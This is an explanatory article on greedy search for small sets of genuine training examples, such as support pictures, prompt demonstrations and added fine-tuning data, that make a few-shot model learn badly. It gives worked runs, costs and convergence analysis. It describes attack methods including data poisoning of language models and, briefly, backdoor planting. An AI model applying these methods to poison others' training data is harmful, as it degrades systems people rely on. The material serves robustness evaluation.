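# Greedy coordinate-wise search for harmful sets of training examples

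## Choosing training examples as a search problem

Greedy coordinate-wise search finds a small set of training examples from which a machine-learning model learns badly. It starts with some set and replaces one whole example at a time (hence "coordinate-wise"), each time choosing the replacement that makes the model's measured performance worst (hence "greedy"). Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, applied the procedure to image classifiers that learn new categories from one, five or ten pictures of each. The search can also be applied to other models that learn from few examples, because it needs only a collection of examples to choose from and a score to make worse.

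### Three ways of learning from a few examples

A few-shot classifier is a model, usually for images, that can learn to distinguish categories that were not in its original training data from a few labelled pictures of each. *Hard-Meta-Dataset++* (Basu, Stanley and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual terms: the labelled pictures are the support set, the separate pictures used to test the adapted classifier are the query set, and the two sets together make a task. A task with five classes and one labelled picture per class is "5-way 1-shot".

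In meta-learning, developers first train the model on many small tasks so that it adapts well to a new one. A prototypical network, one of the simplest designs, turns each support picture into a list of numbers (its features), averages the lists within each class to get a class centre, and assigns every query picture to the nearest centre. Other designs fit a linear classifier to the features, or adjust all the network's weights in a few training steps. With one picture per class, the centre is just that picture's features, so an unusual picture of a snail shifts the whole boundary of the "snail" class. Agarwal and colleagues point to the large number of features relative to pictures as a cause. One of their networks describes each picture with 2,560 numbers, but a 5-way 1-shot task supplies only five pictures from which to fit a classifier.

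Large language models can pick up a task from the prompt alone, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, and the worked examples in the prompt are called demonstrations. In an example from *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a prompt gives Einstein's nationality as German and Newton's as English, then breaks off after "Thomas Edison was", and a model such as GPT-4 continues with "American". In the standard procedure, the user draws input–output pairs at random from a labelled collection, joins them into one text and puts the new question at the end. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, found that reshuffling the same demonstrations changed accuracy nearly as much as replacing them, so a prompt is strictly a sequence rather than a set. To isolate the effect of which demonstrations are chosen, they compared different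 sets under the same ordering rule.

Putting examples in the request is still common. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested commercial models that take a text and a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option. Adding labelled examples similar to the text raised the accuracy of one model, Jev, by 6 to 11 points.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes an existing model's weights by continuing its training on new data. The new dataset can be small. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), for instance, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on between 50 and 5,000 examples for each of 30 tasks. Finding out what a different 50 examples would have done requires training the model again.

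### Slots, pools and trials

These cases share one form. The set of examples has slots, and each slot holds exactly one whole example from a finite pool. A support set for a 5-way 1-shot task has five slots, and its pool is divided by class because only a snail picture can go in the snail slot. A prompt with eight demonstrations has eight slots. Sometimes the slots make up only part of the training data. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) studies examples that an attacker adds to clean fine-tuning data. The search chooses the added examples, and the clean data stay fixed.

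Write Z = (z₁, …, zₙ) for a complete choice, where zᵢ names the candidate in slot i. The objective R(Z) is the number the search tries to worsen, most often the model's accuracy on the query set after it has adapted to Z. Computing R(Z) once is a trial: adapt the model to the complete set, run it on the query set, record the score. The problem is then

minimise R(Z) over all Z whose slots take their contents from the pool,

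subject to whatever the setting imposes, typically a fixed number of examples per class and no candidate used twice. If the score is one that rises as things get worse, such as the model's loss or an attacker's success rate, the search maximises it instead, and nothing else changes. The query set stays the same throughout and shares no examples with the pool. Agarwal and colleagues had 600 pictures of each class and split them at random into 400 candidates and 200 queries, so a five-class task scored each set on 1,000 pictures.

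The amount of computation a trial takes varies enormously. For a prototypical network, a trial requires averaging a few lists of numbers and measuring distances. For a prompt, it requires running the language model on every query with the demonstrations placed before it. For fine-tuning, it requires a full training run followed by an evaluation, and Muhamed and colleagues estimate that a practical budget may allow only a few hundred trials.

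The score measures the complete set, so the search can't just rate each candidate separately and combine the worst-rated ones. There is evidence from the opposite problem, choosing helpful examples, that rating candidates separately is less effective. *Active few-shot segmentation by reinforcing data selection* (2026) compared ways of picking support images for a model that outlines regions in pictures. Choosing the set as a whole did better than two methods that rank images by their individual usefulness, one of which tended to pick several images that looked nearly alike. This is also a reason to score whole sets when searching for harmful ones.

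There are usually too many possible sets to test them all. With five classes, 400 candidates per class and one example chosen from each, there are 400⁵, or about 10¹³, possible sets. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 325 years. With five examples per class, the number rises to about 4 × 10⁵⁴. In the fine-tuning problem, Muhamed and colleagues count about 10²¹ ways to fill nine slots from 900 candidates. When order matters, there are even more possibilities, since eight demonstrations can be arranged in 40,320 ways.

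### Selecting examples and altering them

Most research on harmful training data assumes that someone can change the data. In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) changed the pixels of support images by amounts too small to notice, tuning several images jointly so that the classifier would learn the wrong thing from them. He et al. made similar changes to demonstrations, swapping words for synonyms, changing single characters or appending a few extra tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model processes), but left the labels alone. Labels can also be wrong, whether or not anyone intends harm. When Bodner gave wrong but confusable labels to 30% of the pool from which the prompt's examples came, Jev lost 7.0 points of accuracy and six other models lost 12.6 on average.

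Selection leaves every example as it was. The pictures are real, the labels are correct, and the only thing that varies is which of them the model receives. This makes the resulting failures harder to guard against by inspection. A reviewer can hope to catch a wrong label or a garbled word by looking at one example at a time, but a set of sound examples that happens to teach badly contains no such error. (The two can also combine, as when an attacker first doctors the candidates to plant a backdoor and then chooses among them.)

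The problem can also arise without an attacker. Someone might build a classifier for five new products by photographing and labelling a few of each. It then relies on that one set, so if the set is bad, the classifier will perform poorly even if other sets would have given good results. Agarwal and colleagues raise this concern for uses such as medical imaging and autonomous driving, and they note that people usually choose support examples for labelling at random.

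The choice of examples can also distort research results. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of detecting anomalies from a few reference images (the support set), found that the choice of support set often affected performance as much as the choice of method. Two laboratories that drew different images could therefore rank the same two methods in opposite orders, so the study compares methods on identical support sets. In *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2023) covered 415 papers on this and other kinds of randomness. They warn that a lucky draw can make a method look like the best available, and that a researcher can deliberately create the same impression by reporting only the favourable runs.

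### Why an average says little about the worst set

Researchers usually report a few-shot classifier's mean accuracy over several hundred random tasks, with a confidence interval. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formula for the interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between tasks and T is the number of tasks. Increasing T narrows the interval but does not reduce σ. One classifier in the paper's comparison scored 79.6% plus or minus 0.5 over 600 tasks on a benchmark of texture photographs, which implies a standard deviation of a little over 6 points between single tasks. Some of that variation comes from the support pictures and some from the classes and queries. The interval shows how precisely the experiment estimated the mean, but not how accurate the classifier will be with a particular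 support set, including the worst one.

The standard deviation σ measures the typical spread in accuracy but does not determine how low the worst set scores. Across the models that Li and colleagues tested, which ran up to 27 billion parameters and included GPT-5-nano, changing the demonstration set moved accuracy with an average standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, would still allow roughly one set in 180 to score 30 points below average, though nothing in their data suggests that so many do.

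Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare sets. Suppose that one set in ten thousand is disastrous. Out of 10¹³ sets, a billion would be disastrous, but they would lower the average by at most a hundredth of a point, and an evaluation on 600 random sets would miss all of them 94% of the time. Many evaluations draw far fewer. Li and colleagues compared ten demonstration sets per task, and *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) drew ten for each task and number of examples. If 1% of sets were bad, ten draws would miss all of them about 90% of the time. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) used 128 draws at each size but paired a new support set with each query. This is a reasonable way to estimate an average, but it doesn't measure how any single set performs.

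Those studies set out to measure typical performance, so this is not a fault in them, but finding the worst case requires a search. Finding a damaging set is much stronger evidence than failing to find one, because it proves that such a set exists, and anyone with the model can repeat the trial. The proof holds for the model and query set tested, and the exact score may be too low, because the search picked the lowest of many noisy scores. With 1,000 query pictures, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the lowest of several thousand scores may be five or six points too low. Scoring the chosen set again on new queries corrects for this error, which is far too small to explain a forty-point drop. The search doesn't measure how often a random draw would produce such a set, and Agarwal and colleagues say that the sets they found are not prevalent.

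If the search finds no harmful set, one may still exist among the sets it did not try. Several thousand trials cover less than a billionth of 10¹³ sets, and the search can stop at a set that no single replacement makes worse even when a much worse set exists. On one benchmark, prototypical networks seemed to hold up slightly better than the other methods, but Agarwal and colleagues thought this was probably because the search had got stuck on one of the tasks, not because the networks were more robust.

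### Why gradients do not apply directly

Gradients are machine learning's standard tool for problems with too many possibilities to try. A gradient gives the rate at which the score changes when each adjustable number moves slightly, so an optimiser can improve millions of numbers at once without testing them separately. Oldewage and colleagues could use gradients to find their harmful pixels because brightness varies almost continuously and, in the classifiers they attacked, one can trace the effect of a small change in brightness through the adaptation step to the loss on the query set.

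A slot has no comparable value that can be adjusted gradually. It may hold candidate 17 or candidate 18, but these are unrelated pictures of snails, numbered arbitrarily, with no candidate between them. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2025) describes the same obstacle for large training sets, where one chooses how many times each example appears. That count is a whole number, so the trained model has no derivative with respect to it.

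The usual workaround is to give every candidate a continuous weight and calculate how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Engstrom and colleagues calculate this change through the entire training run, then raise or lower the counts of a random portion of the candidates by one. Basu and colleagues weight every image in the pool, take one gradient step towards higher loss and keep the images with the largest weights in each class.

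Both methods must turn weights back into whole examples, and the approximation can fail at that step. The gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal addition to the data, whereas replacing one picture in a set of five changes a fifth of the classifier's training data. The gradients can also be unusable. Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values with ordinary training routines and had to modify the training before the method worked. Agarwal and colleagues tried a version with weights and found it slower than replacing examples one at a time, though Basu and colleagues later built one that was much faster.

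Computing these gradients also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell predictions over the internet do not normally provide. Trying a set of examples requires only the resulting score, so a search can work without that access if it has a sensible rule for choosing which few thousand of the 10¹³ sets to try.

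## How the search replaces one example at a time

Agarwal and colleagues decide which sets to try by changing one slot at a time and leaving the others as they are. Their procedure, Algorithm 1, needs a trained few-shot classifier, a pool and a query set. It runs as follows:

1. Fill every slot with a random picture of the class that belongs there.
2. Go to the first slot. Put each allowed candidate into it in turn, with the other slots unchanged, and run one trial per candidate.
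3. Keep the candidate that gave the lowest accuracy, then do the same for the next slot.
4. After the last slot, begin another sweep at the first.
5. Stop when a sweep no longer lowers the accuracy, and return the set.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 replace zᵢ with

argmin over c of R(z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, c, zᵢ₊₁, …, zₙ),

which means the candidate c that makes R lowest while everything else in the set stays put. The slot's present occupant is one of the candidates, so the accuracy can never rise from one step to the next. To find the most helpful set instead, the same procedure keeps the candidate with the highest accuracy.

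The paper's pseudocode differs from this list only in putting the random start inside the loop. A program that followed it literally would discard the result of each sweep and start again from new random pictures. It would stop at the first sweep that failed to beat the one before, so it would also tend to return the less harmful of its last two sets. The conference version by Agarwal and colleagues has the same line in the same place, but they write in the text that the second sweep starts from the examples the first one found.

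The paper's own counts support the text. In five one-shot runs of three sweeps each, the search tried 3,592, 3,991, 4,390, 5,188 and 5,986 different sets. Each count is one more than a multiple of 399, as expected if each sweep starts from the set the previous sweep ended with. The search begins with one set, and each visit to a slot adds 399 new ones (400 candidates less the current occupant). A visit adds nothing if no other slot has changed since the last visit to that slot, because the search then tries the same 400 sets again. Starting each sweep from a new random set would have given about 5,988 different sets in every run.

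Agarwal and colleagues also departed from step 5 in their experiments. They always ran three sweeps, because they had found in a separate test that more sweeps changed little.

### One run, from 73.5% to 2.9%

One run, reported in detail, used a task from CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small colour photographs. The task's five classes were "snail", "red pepper", "bed", "plain" and "telephone". The classifier, MetaOptNet-SVM, fits a support vector machine to the photographs' features. A support vector machine is a linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

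The search drew one random picture per class and began with the snail slot. The first snail on the list gave an accuracy of 73.5%, close to this classifier's average on the benchmark. The lowest accuracy among all 400 snails was 53.8%, and the search kept the snail that produced it. It then tried 400 red peppers alongside that snail, and the lowest accuracy fell to 37%. After the search had also gone through the beds, plains and telephones, accuracy was 2.9%.

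An accuracy of 2.9% on 1,000 query pictures means 29 correct answers, while random guessing would get about 200, or 20%. Because the classifier scores so far below chance, it must still be distinguishing many of the pictures but giving them the wrong names.

The random snail that the search started with did not affect which snail it chose (ties aside), because the search tries all 400 snails regardless of which one it starts with. The random pictures in the other four slots did affect the choice, because the search picked the snail that did the most harm alongside that particular pepper, bed, plain and telephone. The search could then replace each of those four pictures, so a second sweep returns to the snail slot and finds which snail does the most harm alongside the current four.

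Much of the drop in accuracy can come early in a sweep. In another CIFAR-FS run that Agarwal and colleagues plotted, after the search had chosen the worst pictures for the first two classes, none of the 400 candidates for the third class could bring accuracy back to 50%.

### What a sweep costs

The search is affordable because the numbers of candidates add up over the slots instead of multiplying. With K classes, J pictures per class and M candidates per class, there are K × J slots. Each slot can take any of its class's M pictures except the J − 1 that the other slots of that class hold. A sweep therefore needs

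K × J × (M − J + 1) trials.

For five classes and 400 candidates per class, this gives the trial counts below. Agarwal and colleagues report the approximate running times for MetaOptNet-SVM on CIFAR-FS, measured on a machine with one V100 GPU.

| Pictures per class | Slots | Candidates per slot | Trials per sweep | Minutes per sweep | Seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 3 | 0.09 |
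| 5 | 25 | 396 | 9,900 | 18 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 50 | 391 | 19,550 | 43 | 0.13 |

The time grows somewhat faster than the number of trials, presumably because fitting a classifier to 50 pictures takes longer than fitting one to five. The kind of classifier affects the time more. On a related benchmark, FC100, sweeps with R2D2, which uses a smaller network and computes its linear classifier directly from a formula, took about 1, 6 and 20 minutes.

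These times are for a single task. Agarwal and colleagues searched 500 one-shot tasks, 100 five-shot tasks and 100 ten-shot tasks, with three sweeps each. At the speeds in the table, finding the worst sets for this one classifier on this one benchmark would take one such machine 380 hours, or nearly 16 days. They also searched for the best sets, which doubles the time.

If every trial is a training run, even one sweep is impractical. The fine-tuning problem that Muhamed and colleagues studied has nine slots and 900 candidates, so a sweep without duplicates would require 9 × 892 = 8,028 training runs. A search limited to a few hundred runs would end before it had finished the first slot.

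### Older methods of the same form

Statisticians and computer scientists have used searches like this for half a century, usually to find good sets. Experimental design involves choosing measurements from a list of candidates so that the results determine a model's unknown quantities as precisely as possible. Fedorov's 1972 exchange algorithm, described in *On Computationally Tractable Selection of Experiments in Measurement-Constrained Regression Models* (2016), scores every swap of a chosen measurement for an unchosen one, makes the best swap, and repeats until no swap helps. Cook and Nachtsheim's 1980 version, described in *Optimal experimental design* (2024), takes the chosen measurements in turn and makes any beneficial swap as soon as it finds one. In k-medoids clustering, the aim is to choose k data points as centres so that the total distance from every point to its nearest centre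 is small. The standard method swaps centres for other points, and *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering* (Schubert and Rousseeuw, 2020) notes that planners were already using such swaps in the 1960s to decide where to put facilities. The closest match to Algorithm 1 is iterated conditional modes, which Besag described in a 1986 paper on restoring "dirty pictures". According to UBC's *ICM UGM Demo*, it goes through the unknown values in order, gives each one the value that makes the whole most probable while the others stay fixed, and stops when a full cycle changes nothing.

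Agarwal and colleagues tested few alternatives to their own design, so the best evidence on some of the choices below comes from these older problems. That evidence may not carry over fully to training examples.

### What to score and which candidates to allow

Algorithm 1 minimises accuracy, which is the number a user would care about, but accuracy is a coarse measure. On 1,000 queries it changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and a replacement may move hundreds of queries closer to a wrong answer without changing any of the model's answers. The loss changes in such cases because it depends on how much probability the model gives to the right answer.

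Maximising the loss can also lead the search to the wrong set. Suppose that with one support set, the model answers 90 of 100 queries correctly and with near certainty, but gives the right class a probability of only 0.0001 on the other ten. Its average loss is about 0.92. With a second set, the model gives the right class a probability of 0.45 and some wrong class 0.5 on every query, so all 100 answers are wrong, but the average loss is only 0.80. A search for the highest loss would keep the first set, despite its 90% accuracy. If accuracy matters most, a sensible compromise is to minimise accuracy and use the loss to choose between candidates with equal accuracy.

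The number of pictures per class is fixed, so any fall in accuracy must come from which pictures the search chose. If any picture could go into any slot, the search could fill the snail slot with a second telephone. With no snail to learn from, the classifier would get all 200 snail queries wrong, whichever pictures the other slots held. Less extreme imbalance also matters. Ochal et al. (2021), in *How Sensitive Are Meta-Learners to Dataset Imbalance?*, found that few-shot learners cope worse with uneven class sizes inside a task than with similarly uneven classes in their original training data.

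The ban on duplicates matters when there are several pictures per class. Without it, the search could put the same misleading snail picture in all five snail slots. In a prototypical network, five copies of a picture average to the same class centre as one copy, so the worst five-shot result would always be at least as bad as the worst one-shot result. Under the ban, the search must find five different snail pictures that are harmful together, though they may look nearly alike.

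### Which replacement to make

Algorithm 1 searches for the worst candidate within a slot but not for the best slot to change, whereas Fedorov's method searches for both. On the snail task, Fedorov's method would run about 2,000 trials to replace one picture, while Algorithm 1 can replace five in the same number of trials. A simpler search than either could accept the first candidate that lowers accuracy and then move to the next slot.

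Most of the evidence from other problems suggests that always making the best swap gives results no better than making the first swap that improves the set. Schubert and Rousseeuw compared the two rules on 59 clustering problems with known best solutions. They measured the remaining error on a scale where 0% is the best solution and 100% is a random choice of centres. From random starts, always making the best swap left an average error of 1.6% and took 5.3 seconds. Making the first improving swap left 1.4% and took a third of a second, although it made about five times as many swaps. The difference in error is no larger than differences they attributed to chance.

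Radová Garajová and Rada (2026), in *Heuristics for the Worst Optimal Value of Interval Transportation Problems*, searched for the levels of supply and demand, within given limits, that make the cheapest delivery plan as expensive as possible. On all ten of their test problems, accepting the first change that raised the cost reached a higher final cost than taking the best change at each step, and it examined about 12 of the 39 possible changes per step. Taking the best change made large gains at first but soon reached a point where no single change helped. *Design, Evaluation and Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) gives the more traditional view that taking the first improvement is faster and taking the best gives better solutions, though it also uses first improvement in its later experiments.

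It is unclear how much of this applies to support sets, because Agarwal and colleagues report only the best-candidate rule. An advantage of that rule is that the 400 trials for a slot are independent, so they can all run at once on enough machines, whereas a search that acts on the first improvement has to wait for each result. Acting on the first improvement also saves fewer trials as the search goes on, because when few replacements still help, it too has to try almost every candidate to find one.

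The two rules differ in how much they depend on the order of the data. Taking the best swap overall gives the same result whatever the order, as *Faster k-Medoids Clustering* (2018) notes, if there are no ties. Taking the first improvement depends on which candidate comes first, so *Medoid Silhouette clustering with automatic cluster number selection* (2023) recommends shuffling the data before each run. Algorithm 1 is somewhere in between, because the order of the snails doesn't affect which snail it picks, but the order of the slots can affect the result. If the search had started with "telephone", it would have chosen a telephone to go with a random snail, and could have ended with a different set.

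Read in the usual way, the loop in the pseudocode fills one slot for each class before returning to the first class for a second picture. Nothing suggests that this order is especially good. Visiting the slots in a new random order on each sweep requires no extra trials and avoids always filling the same class's slot first. *Memetic Algorithms Beat Evolutionary Algorithms on the Class of Hurdle Problems* (2018) uses a random order for this reason in its own search, which also makes one change at a time.

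Ties are common when the score is accuracy, since 400 candidates often share a few hundred possible values. The pseudocode has no rule for breaking them. The simplest rule is to take the first tied candidate on the list, which makes a run repeatable but favours low-numbered pictures. Choosing among them at random removes that bias. If the current picture is one of the tied candidates, it is safer to keep it, because the search can otherwise go on exchanging equally bad pictures without changing the score. Lecture slides from Purdue University (2012) make this change to iterated conditional modes, altering a pixel only if the cost strictly falls, so that the procedure is certain to finish. Ties probably have little effect on the final score. When Schubert and Rousseeuw shuffled the input to a deterministic clustering method, the error varied by about 0.2 points, which they attribute to ties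 and input order.

### Building from nothing and searching inside a text

Forward greedy construction is one of two other greedy searches that are easy to confuse with this one. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the example that does the most damage alongside those already chosen, until the set is full. It never removes an example. Choosing nine examples from 900 this way takes 900 + 899 + … + 892 = 8,064 trials, almost the same as one sweep of replacements.

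The first sweep of Algorithm 1 resembles forward construction because it also settles one slot after another, but the slots it has not yet reached already hold random pictures, so every trial scores a complete set. This is nearly essential for a few-shot classifier, because a support set of one snail picture gives no five-way classifier to score. A prompt with one demonstration, or a training set with one added example, does produce a model that can be tested, so forward construction is possible there. Its weakness is that it starts with the example that does the most harm alone and keeps it even if later additions make it harmless.

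Schubert and Rousseeuw's clustering experiments show how much replacement can improve a greedily built set. The standard k-medoids program builds its first set of centres by forward greedy construction and then improves it with swaps. Construction alone left an average error of 4.0%, and the swaps reduced it to 1.2%. Swaps from random centres reached 1.6%, so most of the quality came from swapping. The forward start mainly saved time by cutting the number of swaps from about 37 to 7. Clustering is a favourable case for forward construction because an extra centre can never increase the total distance, whereas an extra training example can undo the harm that earlier ones did.

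The other search replaces one token at a time within a text, so each position is a slot and the pool is the model's whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 30-token demonstration has about three million possible single-token changes. That is far too many to try one by one, and most would turn the sentence into nonsense. Replacing whole examples keeps each example intact and makes the search much smaller, since each slot has only as many choices as there are examples in the pool. But it can't find a harmful text that isn't already in the pool.

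Experimental design offers a rough comparison between changing part of an example and replacing all of it. A design is a table in which each row is one run of the experiment and each entry is a setting, such as a temperature. Gullion and Walsh (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of greediness on the efficacy of exchange algorithms*, compared a search that changes one entry at a time with one that changes a whole row. On 21 standard problems, with 10,000 random starts each, they found essentially no difference in how often the two reached the best known design. Earlier work by Meyer and Nachtsheim had favoured changing single entries, but it ran each test case only once. The rows in Gullion and Walsh's problems had at most three entries, and any combination of settings was valid. A sentence has many more parts, and they have to fit together, so changing one token at a time may well be more of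 a disadvantage in text.

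## Why the search stops at a local worst case

A search that replaces one example at a time must eventually stop if it makes only replacements that strictly lower accuracy. Each new set then gives lower accuracy than every set before it, so the search can never return to an earlier set, and the pool allows only a finite number of sets.

The final set is a local worst case. In the last sweep, the search tested every candidate in every slot while the other examples stayed fixed, and no replacement lowered accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy method finds a local optimum but consider it effective enough for their purpose.

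This conclusion also depends on the search rejecting ties. If it accepted them, a sweep could end with the same accuracy but a different set. The search might try all 400 snails alongside one telephone, then swap that telephone for an equally harmful one. Another snail might do more harm alongside the new telephone, but the search would stop without trying that pair because accuracy had not fallen during the sweep.

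### How many replacements the search can make

Each replacement lowers the number of correct answers on the 1,000 query pictures by at least one, so a run can make at most 1,000 replacements. A run that starts at 73.5% accuracy has 735 correct answers, so it can make at most 735. Every sweep except the last makes at least one replacement, so such a run could last at most 736 sweeps, or about 37 hours at three minutes per sweep.

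Real runs stop much sooner, judging by the number of distinct sets that Agarwal and colleagues report for five one-shot runs. After the last replacement, the search visits the other four slots once more without finding anything more harmful, and every later visit repeats old trials. The run with 3,592 sets tried new sets on nine visits (9 × 399, plus the starting set), so it made its last replacement on the fifth visit, at the end of the first sweep. Likewise, the runs with 3,991, 4,390 and 5,188 sets made their last replacements on the sixth, seventh and ninth visits, all in the second sweep. These four runs therefore reached a local worst case within their three sweeps. The run with 5,986 sets tried new sets on all fifteen visits. It was still replacing pictures in the third sweep, so it may have ended before reaching a local worst case.

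The limit of 1,000 replacements exists because accuracy is a coarse score. With a finer score, a local search, meaning any method that keeps making small improving changes, can take far longer. *How Easy Is Local Search?* (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988) explains that such a search must halt if there are finitely many solutions, and that it halts quickly if the score has few possible values. Otherwise the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In the simplest case, one construction in the paper amounts to counting down from 2ⁿ − 1 to 0, where the number is the score and the only change allowed is to subtract one. With n = 50, a search from the top takes about 10¹⁵ steps.

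Johnson and colleagues also defined PLS (polynomial-time local search), a class of problems in which one can quickly score any solution and quickly find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. A problem in this class is PLS-complete if a fast method for finding a local optimum of that problem would lead to fast methods for every problem in the class. In the first problem they proved PLS-complete, a solution is a string of zeros and ones, a logic circuit computes its score, and each change flips one digit. This problem closely resembles the search for harmful sets, because it is a slot-by-slot search with two candidates per slot and almost no restriction on the objective.

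A better rule for choosing the next change doesn't always help. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. According to *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (2019), moving one point at a time takes exponentially many steps in the worst case, whatever the rule, although long runs are rare in practice. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, found the same behaviour in a much simpler problem. They arranged variables in a chain, gave each one five possible values, and let it interact only with its immediate neighbours. From their starting point, only one change improves the score at each step, and it adds exactly one. A chain of 41 variables needs 8,388,601 changes, so the score must have more than eight million possible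 values, whereas accuracy on 1,000 queries has only 1,001.

The loss can take practically any value, so a search that maximises it has no such limit unless each replacement must raise the loss by a minimum amount. *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search* (Filmus and Ward, 2012) uses such a requirement to limit the running time of a similar search. If the loss stays between 0 and 10, for instance, and every replacement must raise it by at least 0.01, there can be at most 1,000 replacements. The search then stops at a set whose loss no single replacement can raise by 0.01 or more, which is a slightly weaker condition than being a local worst case.

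### When trials are noisy

The proof relies on each set having one fixed score. A classifier that fits a linear boundary to the support set meets this condition, because the same pictures and queries always give the same accuracy. The score is not fixed when a trial involves chance, as when fine-tuning shuffles the training data or a language model samples its answers. Suppose two sets have true accuracies of 60% and 61%, and each measurement can be off by a couple of percentage points. If the search measures both sets again on every visit, either can appear lower, and the search can move back and forth between them indefinitely.

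Storing each set's first score restores the proof, because the scores the search compares then stay fixed. But the set where the search stops is a local worst case only according to those stored scores. A chosen set's stored score tends to be too low, which overstates its harm, so a candidate that actually does more harm might fail to beat it.

However, *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) shows that simpler random searches can succeed even when a constant fraction of measurements is wrong, provided that they store the current solution's score instead of measuring it again. A second measurement can make a good solution look bad, and the search may then replace it with one that is truly worse.

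Another approach is to reduce the noise. In *Blind Random Search with Noisy Loss Measurements*, Zhou and Jiang (2026) studied a search that draws candidates at random from all the possibilities. They averaged repeated measurements and accepted a candidate only if its apparent improvement exceeded a margin. With both changes, the true loss eventually stops rising from one step to the next, and the search converges with probability one. Noise can sometimes help, however. In *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018), a mistaken measurement lets a search that changes one digit at a time leave a local optimum where it would otherwise have stayed for ever.

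### An example with nine sets

Even without noise, the search can stop far from the global worst case. In the following example, slot A can hold A1, A2 or A3 and slot B can hold B1, B2 or B3. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for each of the nine possible sets.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 78 | 70 | 66 |
| A2 | 62 | 74 | 71 |
| A3 | 69 | 73 | 12 |

The global worst case is A3 with B3, at 12%. Suppose the search starts with A1 and B1 and updates slot A first. With B1, the three candidates for slot A give 78%, 62% and 69%, so the search chooses A2. With A2, the candidates for slot B give 62%, 74% and 71%, so it keeps B1. Revisiting slot A changes nothing, and the search stops at 62%.

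When the search starts with B2, it first chooses A1 (70% accuracy), then B3 (66%), and in the second sweep A3, which lowers accuracy to 12%. When it starts with B3, it chooses A3 immediately. The initial content of slot A makes no difference. Of the nine possible starts, the three with B1 therefore end at 62% and the other six reach 12%.

The result also depends on which slot the search updates first. If it updates slot B first, it gets stuck from the three starts that contain A2, and the start with A1 and B1 now leads to 12%. A search that makes the best of all possible replacements at each step, as Fedorov's method does, still gets stuck from three starts (A1 with B1, A2 with B1, and A2 with B2).

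Several random starts make failure less likely. With slot A first, each start has a one-in-three chance of containing B1, so three independent starts all miss the global worst case with probability 1/27, or about 4%. In a real problem, nobody knows this chance in advance. If only one start in a thousand led to the global worst case, three starts would miss it 99.7% of the time. More starts are also not guaranteed to find a different stopping point efficiently. Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi (2025), in *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy—But What about Two?*, proved that for several standard problems, including an unweighted form of Max-Cut, one local optimum is easy to find but finding a second is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

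A search that changes both slots at once escapes the 62% set because it tries A3 with B3. In this example, that means trying all nine sets, and the number of pairs to try grows quickly with the number of slots and candidates.

### How interactions create stopping points

At the set with 62% accuracy, replacing A2 with A3 raises accuracy by 7 points, and replacing B1 with B3 raises it by 9. Making both replacements lowers accuracy to 12%. If the two effects were additive, accuracy would be 78%, so the interaction is −66 points. The search rejects each replacement because it raises accuracy on its own, so it never tests both together.

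Biologists study the same problem in evolution, where the slots are positions in a genetic sequence, the candidates are the variants at each position and the score is reproductive success. Evolution favors high scores, so the local optima are peaks. When two changes each reverse the direction of the other's effect, as in the example, biologists call this reciprocal sign epistasis. Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026) explain in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* that there can be more than one peak only if such pairs exist, and that K peaks require at least K − 1 of them. Such pairs don't guarantee several peaks, however.

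If the effects of training examples don't interact, the score of a set is a constant plus a separate contribution from each example. The most harmful candidate for a slot is then the same whatever the other slots hold, so one sweep over the slots finds the global worst case.

This remains true when duplicates are banned, as long as an example does the same harm in every slot of its class. Suppose a class has five slots, and consider its five most harmful examples. When the search visits one slot, the other four can hold at most four of those examples, so at least one is still available. The search takes the most harmful available example, which must be one of the five. After it has visited all five slots, each holds a different example from that group, so together they hold all five.

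The argument fails when a demonstration's effect depends on its position, as it can in a prompt. Suppose that demonstration X lowers the model's accuracy by 10 points in either of two positions, Y lowers it by 9 points in the first position and not at all in the second, and every other candidate is harmless. A search that fills the first position first will choose X, and nothing it can then put in the second position does any more harm. It stops at a loss of 10 points, although Y followed by X would lower accuracy by 19. The effects are additive here, but the search changes one position at a time, and reaching the more harmful arrangement requires changing both.

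**Scores with no pattern.** At the opposite extreme, every set has an independent random score, so one set's score reveals nothing about those of similar sets. With S slots and M candidates for each, a set has S(M − 1) neighbours that differ from it in one slot. The set is a local worst case if it scores lowest in a group of 1 + S(M − 1) sets, consisting of itself and its neighbours. Each member of the group is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability is

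1/(1 + S(M − 1)).

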